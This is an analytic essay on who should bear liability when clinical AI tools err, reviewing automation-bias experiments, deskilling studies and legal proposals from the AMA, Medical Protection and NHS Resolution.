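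None of the experiments can predict a verdict. Participants read a short summary, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and discusses the case. The treatment study also used a single story about one drug, and its participants rated the doctor's conduct but did not decide whether anyone should pay. Still, the results consistently show that disagreeing with a tool can make a clinician look worse when the tool was right or recommended standard care.

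### The double bind

Smith and colleagues argue that a clinician can go wrong by following a mistaken tool or by ignoring a correct one, and that she often cannot tell which she is doing. She cannot question an opaque tool as she could a colleague, and the hospital probably bought it because it finds patterns she would miss, so her own doubts are weak evidence that the tool is wrong. This makes it harder to justify giving her all the responsibility.

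The experiments suggest that a radiologist who misses a brain bleed faces considerably more legal risk if the AI caught it than if the AI missed it too. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects radiologists to respond by agreeing with AI more often, which would mean more follow-up scans, anxiety and expense for patients who turn out to be healthy. The clinician's power to refuse the advice is one of the main reasons for holding her responsible, but fear of liability may discourage her from using that power.

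Defenders of clinician responsibility can reply that a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. Doctors have always had to act on evidence that might mislead them, such as a falsely normal blood test, and a doctor who reasonably relied on such a test has usually done nothing wrong. The same should be true of a doctor who reasonably followed a mistaken tool or had a good reason for rejecting a correct one. If she writes down her reasons at the time, as the Medical Council of New Zealand advises when a rejection has significant implications, a court can judge the decision by what she knew then.

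Some doctors do not seem to feel trapped. The General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* describes interviews in which doctors who used AI recognised its risks and felt confident managing them. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, quotes an interviewee who saw no problem in disagreeing with a tool's advice, because "at least it's asked the question". However, confidence is a poor guide to whether clinicians catch wrong outputs, which researchers have tested separately.

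The case for holding the clinician responsible is strongest when she has evidence of her own. A radiologist can look at the film, so she doesn't have to rely only on the software's "clear" result. The case is weaker for a tool that combines hundreds of entries in a patient's record into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can examine the patient, but she cannot repeat the calculation, and the patient may look well when the score is high. If she doesn't know how often such scores are wrong, it is unclear when she could reasonably reject one.

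Smith and colleagues concede that their argument would have "less bite" if tools could provide adequate explanations, although they doubt this will happen as systems become more complex. WHO's experts, however, recognised that clinicians may not need full explanations. A clinician with reliable error rates for patients like hers would have much of what she needs to justify following or rejecting a tool, but the developer and the hospital would have to supply those rates.

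### The liability sink

A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal blame for a system's errors but had no means to prevent them. Smith and colleagues use a related term, "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In their view, the clinician similarly protects the software company, which sells its product as able to do what clinicians cannot and then describes it as merely advisory.

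Suppose an update made the chest X-ray software worse at finding small tumours, and the developer did not tell the hospital. The hospital, expecting the software to save time, had given each radiologist more films to read. A radiologist then misses a small tumour that the software also missed. She had some control over the outcome, since she might have seen the tumour with more time, but she could not have prevented the update or the heavier workload. If she alone is liable, she bears the consequences of two decisions that other people made, and the developer and the hospital have little reason to decide differently next time.

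Smith and colleagues hold a person morally responsible only if she was free to act otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A clinician is formally free to ignore a tool, but a national health body may have endorsed it, her hospital may have paid for it, and her insurer and her patient may expect her to use it. A developer chooses to sell its software and can foresee from its own tests that some patients will receive wrong results. Smith and colleagues conclude that clinicians and developers should share responsibility.

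One reply is that the clinician seldom pays, because her employer usually has to compensate the patient. But Smith and colleagues point out that a lawsuit can still harm her personally and professionally. Making the employer pay also gives the developer little incentive to make the software safer than it needs to be to sell. A doctor who runs her own practice and buys the tool herself may not have an employer's protection. Medical Protection advises clinicians to be cautious about agreeing to indemnify AI suppliers against claims. A doctor who agreed to this could have to pay for the supplier's mistake as well as her own.

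A clinician who distrusts a tool can also speak up. The General Medical Council expects doctors to raise concerns about technology that may put patients at risk, and a radiologist who noticed a run of missed tumours and kept quiet would deserve some blame. But a radiologist may not notice the pattern if she sees only a few of the misses, months apart, and she can't report an update she has never heard of. The hospital is more likely to find the pattern. At the trust that Nouis and colleagues studied, an administrator described logging every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it, so that repeated errors led to an investigation of both the algorithm and its users.

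Defenders can also say that holding the clinician responsible does not excuse anyone else. This is their best reply, and it is consistent with the General Medical Council's position, but they must then give up the claim that she should answer for every harm. She would answer for how she read the film with the time and information she had, the hospital for the workload, and the developer for the update.

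Even this narrower claim depends on a clinician making the decision. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) set up a group to advise its members on regulating AI in medicine, especially tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. If software renews a prescription that no doctor has seen, a medical board has no final human decision to judge. The board could still ask whether a doctor should have allowed the software to act alone, but that doctor may never have met the patient.

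## Whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

Holding clinicians responsible protects patients only if clinicians can tell when a tool is wrong and if being responsible makes them more careful. Researchers usually test the first condition by planting errors in a tool's advice and measuring how often clinicians accept them. They can test the second by telling different groups of clinicians different things about who will be held responsible for the result.

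### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

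Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. Both groups received sound advice in three of the cases, so the loss in the other three was probably about twice as large as the difference in these averages.

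The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest that it is. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians in nine US states made treatment decisions alone, with inaccurate AI predictions, and with those predictions withheld. Inaccurate predictions made them less accurate than they were alone and led them to overtreat and undertreat more patients. Withholding the predictions removed much of the harm, but clinicians then undertreated patients more often. They may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance, and a radiologist could take an X-ray without marks the same way.

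Clinicians sometimes make the same error as an AI tool without being influenced by it, because difficult cases mislead both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see the suggestions in 140 consultations but not in the other 120. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the suggestions visible and 19 of 47 (40%) with them hidden. Most of the matching errors made with the suggestions visible would therefore probably have occurred anyway, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance (P=.09).

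Overall, after adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. In the easiest quarter of cases, however, they did about 8 points worse with its advice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

Published rates of automation bias vary so much partly because some include errors that clinicians would have made without the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% in a pathology experiment, counting only errors that participants were unlikely to have made without the AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the software in 70% of the cases where it missed something, but that figure includes abnormalities they would have missed on their own.

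Most of these experiments took place outside ordinary care. *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU* (Choudhury and Urena, 2022), a commentary on intensive care for children, argues that researchers tend to test AI under unrealistically calm conditions, and that burnt-out clinicians may struggle to spot its flaws. Some reassuring evidence comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so the doctors apparently did not just copy the chatbot. But this comparison did not test how doctors responded when the chatbot was wrong.

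### Earlier experiments with images

Researchers first noticed automation bias in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two errors it causes. People act on incorrect advice, or they overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it. A radiologist who misses a tumour on a film the system did not mark may have made the second error.

In breast screening, radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an early study in which incorrect marks led people reading the images to miss cancers they had identified without the software.

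*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers managed 82.3% and 45.5%.

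These figures probably overstate the danger in a hospital, which would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. But the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and a good tool gives clinicians much longer runs than that, so real users may have even more reason to trust the next output.

In a study by Gaube and colleagues, also described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, people wrote all the advice that participants received, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy whether or not they thought it came from an AI.

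### Which errors get through

Clinicians reject some wrong outputs far more often than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two radiologists corrected 63% of the software's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those about small ones, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. A hospital that knows how often its radiologists overrule a tool in general may therefore know little about how often they catch the errors it worries about most.

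When radiologists overrule a tool, they are often right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76 of them. This strongly supports letting clinicians override outputs. However, the count leaves out wrong outputs that most of the radiologists accepted, so it does not show how many of the software's errors they missed.

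Average accuracy can rise while particular errors become harder to catch, so a hospital that checks only the average could miss the problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed middle-ear infections from images, first alone and then with suggestions from an invented AI. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The suggestions were correct for 18 images and wrong for three, and the gap in accuracy between these two sets of images widened once participants saw the suggestions.

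Software can also make clinicians' errors more alike. In the fetal ultrasound study, the readers became much more accurate with AI, and agreement between them rose from 26% to 72%. More agreement is welcome when the software is right, but if two clinicians agree because both followed the software's marks, the second opinion adds little. This is a good reason to hide the marks from at least one of them.

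A wrong output may be hardest to catch when the clinician has already made the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI repeated pathologists' faulty estimates of how much of a sample was tumour. The AI's agreement reinforced those estimates, which the researchers called "false confirmation". In the case of the missed tumour, a radiologist who had already seen nothing suspicious would have become more confident when the software marked nothing either. Although reading the film first protects her from following the software into an error, it cannot prevent false confirmation.

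### Explanations, training and experience

Explaining AI outputs to clinicians has had mixed results. Of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 53 dealt with explaining outputs or showing how uncertain they were. Thirty-eight reported benefits, such as better accuracy, and 22 found that some formats added to clinicians' mental workload or made them rely on the AI too much. Some studies must have found both, since the two numbers add up to more than 53.

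An explanation helps a clinician catch an error only if it contains something she can check. If a heat map highlights a rib, a radiologist may see at once that the suspicious shadow is only bone. A fluent paragraph supporting a wrong diagnosis may just make the diagnosis more convincing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve their answers, or made them worse, after seeing a biased response from a language model. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, although the estimates were extremely imprecise.

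Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course in AI, and many still accepted planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the course helped. Hospitals should not treat a training certificate as proof that a clinician will notice a wrong output.

Clinical experience seems to offer more protection. In the mammography experiment, it reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, though very experienced radiologists still got more than half of those cases wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study using written breast-imaging cases, doctors at the higher of two training levels had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). Among the 259 US clinicians, inaccurate predictions affected physicians less than they did advanced practice providers, such as nurse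 practitioners. A hospital that uses AI to let less experienced staff work alone may therefore be relying on the people least able to catch the AI's mistakes.

Warnings about a particular case look more promising than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating calculated using three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

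The physicians received both kinds of cue, so the result does not show which one helped. The ratings would fail if all the models made the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could then do more harm than no light.

### Loss of skill after regular use

A clinician catches a wrong output mainly by comparing it with her own judgement, which regular use of a tool may weaken. The UNESCO Chair at AUP's *Scaling AI in Health Responsibly* reports that Professor Roda raised this concern at a workshop co-organised by the OECD. Roda argued that validating outputs is too narrow a form of human oversight, because people who leave analysis to AI for long periods gradually lose the ability to detect its errors.

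The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists who had begun to use software that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate in procedures without the software fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The colonoscopy study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

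A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures. Each worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

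Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the share was practically the same in the first and last phases. Among the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

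The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the endoscopists were still using the software for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the software had been withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The results may also differ because the experienced endoscopists in their study gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it.

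The Norwegian result also does not rule out some loss of skill. Three of the less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. This group was on average 17 months further into the study by then, and what they had learned in that time could have hidden a decline. Six of the 13 endoscopists found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same.

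Neither study tested whether endoscopists became worse at noticing the software's mistakes, and finding a polyp on live video may have little in common with reading a still X-ray. Even before the question is settled, a hospital can have clinicians read some films without the software each month and track the results. If clinicians normally record a first finding before the software's marks appear, the hospital can use those records instead.

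### Whether responsibility makes clinicians more careful

Even clinicians who can detect errors may not make the effort to look for them. People who want to hold clinicians responsible expect them to check more carefully if they must answer for mistakes. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in an online experiment with Chinese physicians in December 2025 and January 2026.

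Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96, or 24 per group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. Before starting, three groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. The statement gave the physician full responsibility in one group and divided it equally in another. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received neither a statement nor reminders.

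For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 7. She then saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, with reasons for it. If the two diagnoses matched, she went on to the next case. If they differed, the system prompted her to keep or change hers, and she rated her confidence again.

| Group | Final accuracy | Calibration score (lower is better) |
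|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full physician responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders on disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. The control group may also have assumed that they were responsible, as doctors usually are, so the statement may have given the other group no new information. The result is therefore weak evidence that responsibility has no effect on care, but it suggests that reminding doctors of a responsibility they already have is unlikely to improve their diagnoses much.

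Physicians who shared responsibility equally with the developers got about one fewer case right in every ten than the control group, though this difference could be due to chance (P=.07). Liu and Wu suggest that sharing may have made the physicians feel less personally responsible, but they did not measure this. The finding is a reason for hospitals to be careful about what they tell clinicians about responsibility, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should help pay for a harm afterwards.

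The group with reminders on disagreement did best, with a gain of 12.5 percentage points over the control group (P=.004), or between one and two more correct diagnoses out of ten. The trial cannot show whether the reminders helped physicians catch the AI's errors, because Liu and Wu give no accuracy figure for GPT-5.2's own advice. If the advice was usually right, the physicians could have improved by accepting it more often.

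The physicians' revisions make the result harder to interpret. All four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the advice. Physicians in the equal-sharing and reminder groups then changed their diagnoses more often than the others, at similar rates, but the reminder group ended up 22 points more accurate than the equal-sharing group. The reminders may have helped physicians choose which diagnoses to change. To find out, researchers would need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

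The confidence results are also difficult to take at face value. Liu and Wu converted each confidence rating to a scale from 0 to 1, counted a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and defined calibration as the absolute difference:

calibration = |confidence − accuracy|

A physician who chose 6 out of 7 would have a confidence of 0.83. She would score 0.17 if she was right and 0.83 if she was wrong. For a group's scores on individual cases to average 0.040, its members would have to choose 7 for a right diagnosis or 1 for a wrong one in at least three-quarters of cases. This is implausible for physicians who got 28% of their diagnoses wrong, because they would have had to submit most of those wrong diagnoses with no confidence.

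The score probably compares each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy. A physician who was right in seven of ten cases, with an average confidence of 0.74, would then score 0.04, even if she was just as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones. A physician with a low score of this kind knows roughly how often she is right, but she may not know which of her diagnoses to doubt, and she would need to know that to catch a wrong output.

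The experiment was small, and the physicians knew which arrangement they were in. They treated no real patients and faced no lawsuit or disciplinary hearing for mistakes, so the statements could only imitate the pressure of actual responsibility. Nearly nine in ten of the physicians were 40 or younger. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might ignore the reminders after seeing them many times.

For the missed tumour, the most serious limitation is that physicians who agreed with the AI had no opportunity to reconsider, so errors they shared with it went uncorrected. The radiologist and the software both classed the film as normal, so she would not have seen a reminder that appears only when the two disagree.

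### What effective oversight requires

Clinicians need time to check a tool's output, although experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. In the experiment on false confirmation, time pressure weakened the effect. A simpler reason to protect reading time is that advice takes time to consider. The Spanish doctors' consultations lasted 11% longer with the assistant.

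Extra time does little to help a radiologist who has nothing to check the output against. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. The radiologist should therefore have the patient's symptoms, the earlier films and the software's error rates. The traffic-light trial suggests that such information can help when it appears beside the recommendation. Error rates would probably help less in a manual she read a year ago.

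A clinician also needs the authority to override the tool. That authority alone achieves little, since participants in these experiments were generally free to reject the tool's advice and many still accepted its errors. It can have even less effect in a hospital if clinicians are blamed more for wrongly disagreeing with the tool than for wrongly agreeing with it. Hospitals could reduce that pressure by reviewing both kinds of mistake equally carefully.

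Prompts should appear while a clinician can still change her mind, as Penda found when it moved AI Consult's checks to earlier in the visit. Some prompts should appear when she disagrees with the tool, but others must cover cases where the two agree. For example, the system could prompt a radiologist to look again when a film seems clear but the request mentions a cough that has lasted for weeks. These prompts should be rare enough that she still pays attention to them. Some errors shared by the clinician and the tool will get past any prompt, so colleagues need to re-read a sample of films reported as normal, without seeing the tool's marks or the first report.

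## The case for dividing responsibility by control

Radiologists rarely choose their software, set its threshold or decide how many films they must read in a session, yet these choices affect whether they catch a wrong output. An alternative to holding them responsible for the whole result is to assign each risk to the party best able to know of it and prevent it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied this idea to accidents in 1970, arguing that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. WHO's 2024 guidance uses a similar test, based on which party is best placed to deal with a risk.

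The test has to cover what a party could reasonably have found out, as well as what it knew. Otherwise a hospital could escape responsibility by never testing its software, and a developer by never asking hospitals about missed tumours.

### What each party would answer for

The developer chooses the training data, runs the first tests and writes the instructions. *AI liability*, from Becker's Hospital Review, sets out the proposed Pillay Framework, which would hold developers accountable for design choices, data integrity, performance claims, known limitations and the disclosure of updates. If a new version of the chest X-ray software finds fewer small tumours than the old one, the developer is the only party that could have compared the two before release.

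Under the same proposal, health systems are responsible for careful purchasing, local testing, cybersecurity, fitting the tool into clinical work and training staff. Local testing matters because a model that does well in one hospital may do badly in another, as the IT services company Cognizant points out in *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Its example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that missed 67% of sepsis cases in an external validation. The FDA had not cleared the tool, so only the hospitals using it had any oversight of it. A hospital could have estimated the miss rate by comparing a few months of alerts with the final diagnoses, which a doctor treating one patient could not have done.

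Clinicians would be responsible for using the tool appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and recording when they relied on it or overrode it. In the missed tumour case, the radiologist would therefore be responsible only for how she read the film.

The Pillay Framework also requires a clinician to make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. This is compatible with dividing responsibility only if earlier decisions also carry responsibility. Otherwise, a developer could formally accept all its duties and then blame the clinician who signed the report.

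### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published two documents on the subject in October 2026. The first, published on 13 October, covers agentic AI, systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. In it, the AMA asks health care providers to establish what function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can perform that function, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for its risks and outcomes. Kallur writes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA wants accountability to depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

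Under these four criteria, responsibility can fall to different people. The medical director may have the authority to approve a threshold, while the developer knows how many tumours it will miss and the radiologist has the last chance to prevent harm to a particular patient. The criteria are most useful for finding in advance where authority and knowledge are separated, so that the developer can tell the medical director how many tumours the threshold will miss before she decides whether to approve it.

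The second document is an issue brief on liability, released on 29 October. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes it as building on the earlier guidance. The AMA holds that physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises its argument that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. In its press release, the AMA says that clear accountability would protect patients and support responsible innovation.

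*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the issue brief also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. If a medical practice has agreed to indemnify a developer, a court may order the developer to pay a patient, and the developer can then recover the money from the practice. The developer therefore keeps control of the software without bearing the cost of its faults.

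On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further and committed the association to seeking state and federal laws that protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. The policy would also protect physicians who choose not to use a tool or decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

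The rule on required use fits the principle of dividing responsibility by control well. A hospital that makes every radiologist use one product should be responsible for the choice of product, because it made that choice for them. Radiologists can still read the film themselves, so compulsory use of the software should not excuse one who barely looked at the film.

### Medical Protection and the UK's product law

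Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit also known as the Medical Protection Society, published a paper in June 2026 calling for a change in the law. The organisation is concerned that clinicians may face a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice and become a liability sink if they follow bad advice. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that this concern covers AI scribes and software that sorts patients by urgency, as well as diagnostic tools.

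The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability on the producers of defective products, but courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. A patient harmed by a stand-alone AI tool would therefore usually have to show that someone was careless. Medical Protection wants the law to close this gap by treating AI as a product, and points out that European legislators have already changed their rules to include it.

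The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that examines how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view of the existing law in a consultation paper in early 2026. It thought the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI supplied on its own. The same chest X-ray software might therefore be covered if it came inside an X-ray machine, but not if the hospital sent images to the developer over the internet. The developer has at least as much control in the second case, since it runs the software itself, so the distinction is hard to defend if responsibility follows control.

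Phillips, who works for the patent and trade mark firm Marks & Clerk, notes that the position is not completely settled and that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, plans to review product liability. She also reports that the taskforce argues for negligence law because it adapts to the facts. A court can consider what the developer, the hospital and the clinician each knew and could do, whereas strict liability would concentrate the cost on the manufacturer.

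In theory, negligence follows control more closely than product liability does, but a patient has to pay for the investigation into who controlled what. Product liability is strict, but under the 1987 Act a producer can avoid it if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed the producer to discover the defect. If Parliament extended the Act to software, a developer could use that defence for a fault nobody could have found, but probably not for one that better testing would have revealed.

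### Do doctors want a shield?

The AMA lobbies for physicians, and Medical Protection helps its member doctors with claims, so it would probably save money if more of the liability moved to developers. Neither is neutral about how much responsibility doctors should bear, so their proposals deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's contract.

Critics can find plenty in the AMA's record to suggest that it wants to protect physicians from liability. In its position on the federal government's 2025 AI action plan, the AMA supported both apportioning liability appropriately and limiting physicians' liability for AI errors. It also opposed a liability proposal in a federal rule against discrimination in health care. According to the AMA's principles on AI, the final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. That duty seems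 compatible with the control physicians have. A physician cannot inspect a tool's training data, but she may notice that it repeatedly underestimates pain in one group of patients.

A more serious problem is that the November policy would protect both a physician who followed a tool as intended and one who declined to follow it. Read literally, this includes a physician who ignored a correct warning without thinking about it. The policy would then remove the reason to check carefully that supporters of clinician responsibility care about most.

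The AMA's defenders can reply that doctors currently risk blame for either choice, and the experiments with mock jurors partly support them. Required insurance would also let a patient who lost her claim against the doctor collect from the company. The AMA still expects a good deal of doctors. Under a framework it wrote with the Digital Medicine Society, physicians must exercise clinical judgement and see that AI is implemented safely, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. A speaker on an AMA panel went further and called physicians "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though she also wanted developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and cannot do, according to Medical Economics.

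The replies justify protecting only reasonable decisions. A legislature could protect a doctor who had a clinical reason for accepting or rejecting the advice and recorded that reason when the decision was important. The law would then cover a radiologist who dismissed a mark because an earlier film showed the same harmless scar, but not one who dismissed it without examining it. This would remove the extra risk of disagreeing with a machine while leaving the ordinary duty of care in place.

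The AMA's proposal that vendors should pay for "defective" products also leaves some cases uncovered. Suppose the chest X-ray software misses 10% of visible tumours, the developer says so clearly, and no comparable product does better. A court may well decide that the software is not defective. If the radiologist was also careful, dividing responsibility by control leaves a patient whose tumour was missed with nobody to sue.

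### What hospitals and developers say

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. Bettelheim reports that this is because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. This is a good argument for making developers explain and repair faults, but a weaker one for making them responsible for finding faults. A hospital can count the tumours its software missed without knowing how the software works, whereas the developer has to rely on hospitals' reports.

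Small hospitals have a better argument, because they may see too few cases to notice a fault. Imagine a hospital where 20 patients a year have a lung tumour visible on an X-ray, and software that should miss 10% of such tumours. The hospital would expect two misses a year. If an update doubled the miss rate, it would expect four, but even without the fault it would have four or more by chance in about 13% of years. If 50 similar hospitals sent their results to the developer, the developer would see misses rise from about 100 to 200 a year, an increase too large to be explained by chance. The hospitals should therefore report what happened to their patients, and the developer should combine the reports and warn everyone.

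Developers and device makers worry about the added burden. AdvaMed, which represents US device makers, wants the FDA to keep its existing approaches to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Matching the burden to the risk is sensible, and the Pillay Framework does the same for clinicians. But someone has to find out what the risk is once hospitals start using the product, and a developer that resists monitoring has a weaker argument that hospitals should have noticed the fault.

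A developer can also fairly object to paying for conditions it does not control. It does not decide whether the radiologist is tired, whether the family doctor mentions the cough or whether the hospital has enough staff. If courts made it pay for these, it might withdraw from busy hospitals, which may need help most. Dividing responsibility by control answers this objection better than collective responsibility does, because the developer would pay only for the part it controls.

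### Contracts that move liability

A developer that accepts this division in principle can still undo it in a contract. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement may have described the work accurately. But if such a clause is enough to protect a developer, any developer can add one, and a patient who has never seen the contract loses a possible source of compensation.

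One case is poor evidence of a trend. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was speaking of AI in general, and his claim that "you can't just hold the end user responsible" applies more easily to a chatbot's user than to a radiologist, who has professional duties.

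Hospitals and developers sometimes have good reasons to move a risk by contract. A large hospital group might accept more liability in exchange for a lower price, and insure itself. Moving a risk is most defensible when the hospital takes on one it can reduce, such as the risk of untrained staff using the software. It is least defensible when a doctor in a small practice accepts standard terms that make her pay for a fault in the developer's training data. She cannot negotiate the terms or correct the data, and she may not be insured for such a promise.

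NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, covers such contracts in its AI guidance. It advises NHS organisations to require manufacturers to have an appropriate level of indemnity cover and to establish a clear "route of recovery" if a patient claims. An organisation may carry the risk itself, but NHS Resolution warns that this could expose it to additional liability. It also warns that harm from some AI devices may take years to appear, and that product liability law may not cover such delayed harm.

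The guidance confirms that NHS Resolution's existing schemes cover clinical care that involves AI. Cover continues even if an employee uses a tool outside the approved process, provided they use it in their job to diagnose, treat or care for NHS patients. A patient is therefore less likely to lose compensation because a clinician broke a hospital rule. The cover also extends to trials and pilot projects in which a member organisation treats NHS patients. It does not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence after a wilful departure from the process.

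NHS Resolution expects claimants to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than they sue the developer. This makes the hospital's contract with the developer particularly important in England. The hospital pays the patient first, and if it has no right to recover money from the developer, taxpayers may bear the whole cost of a fault the hospital could not have prevented.

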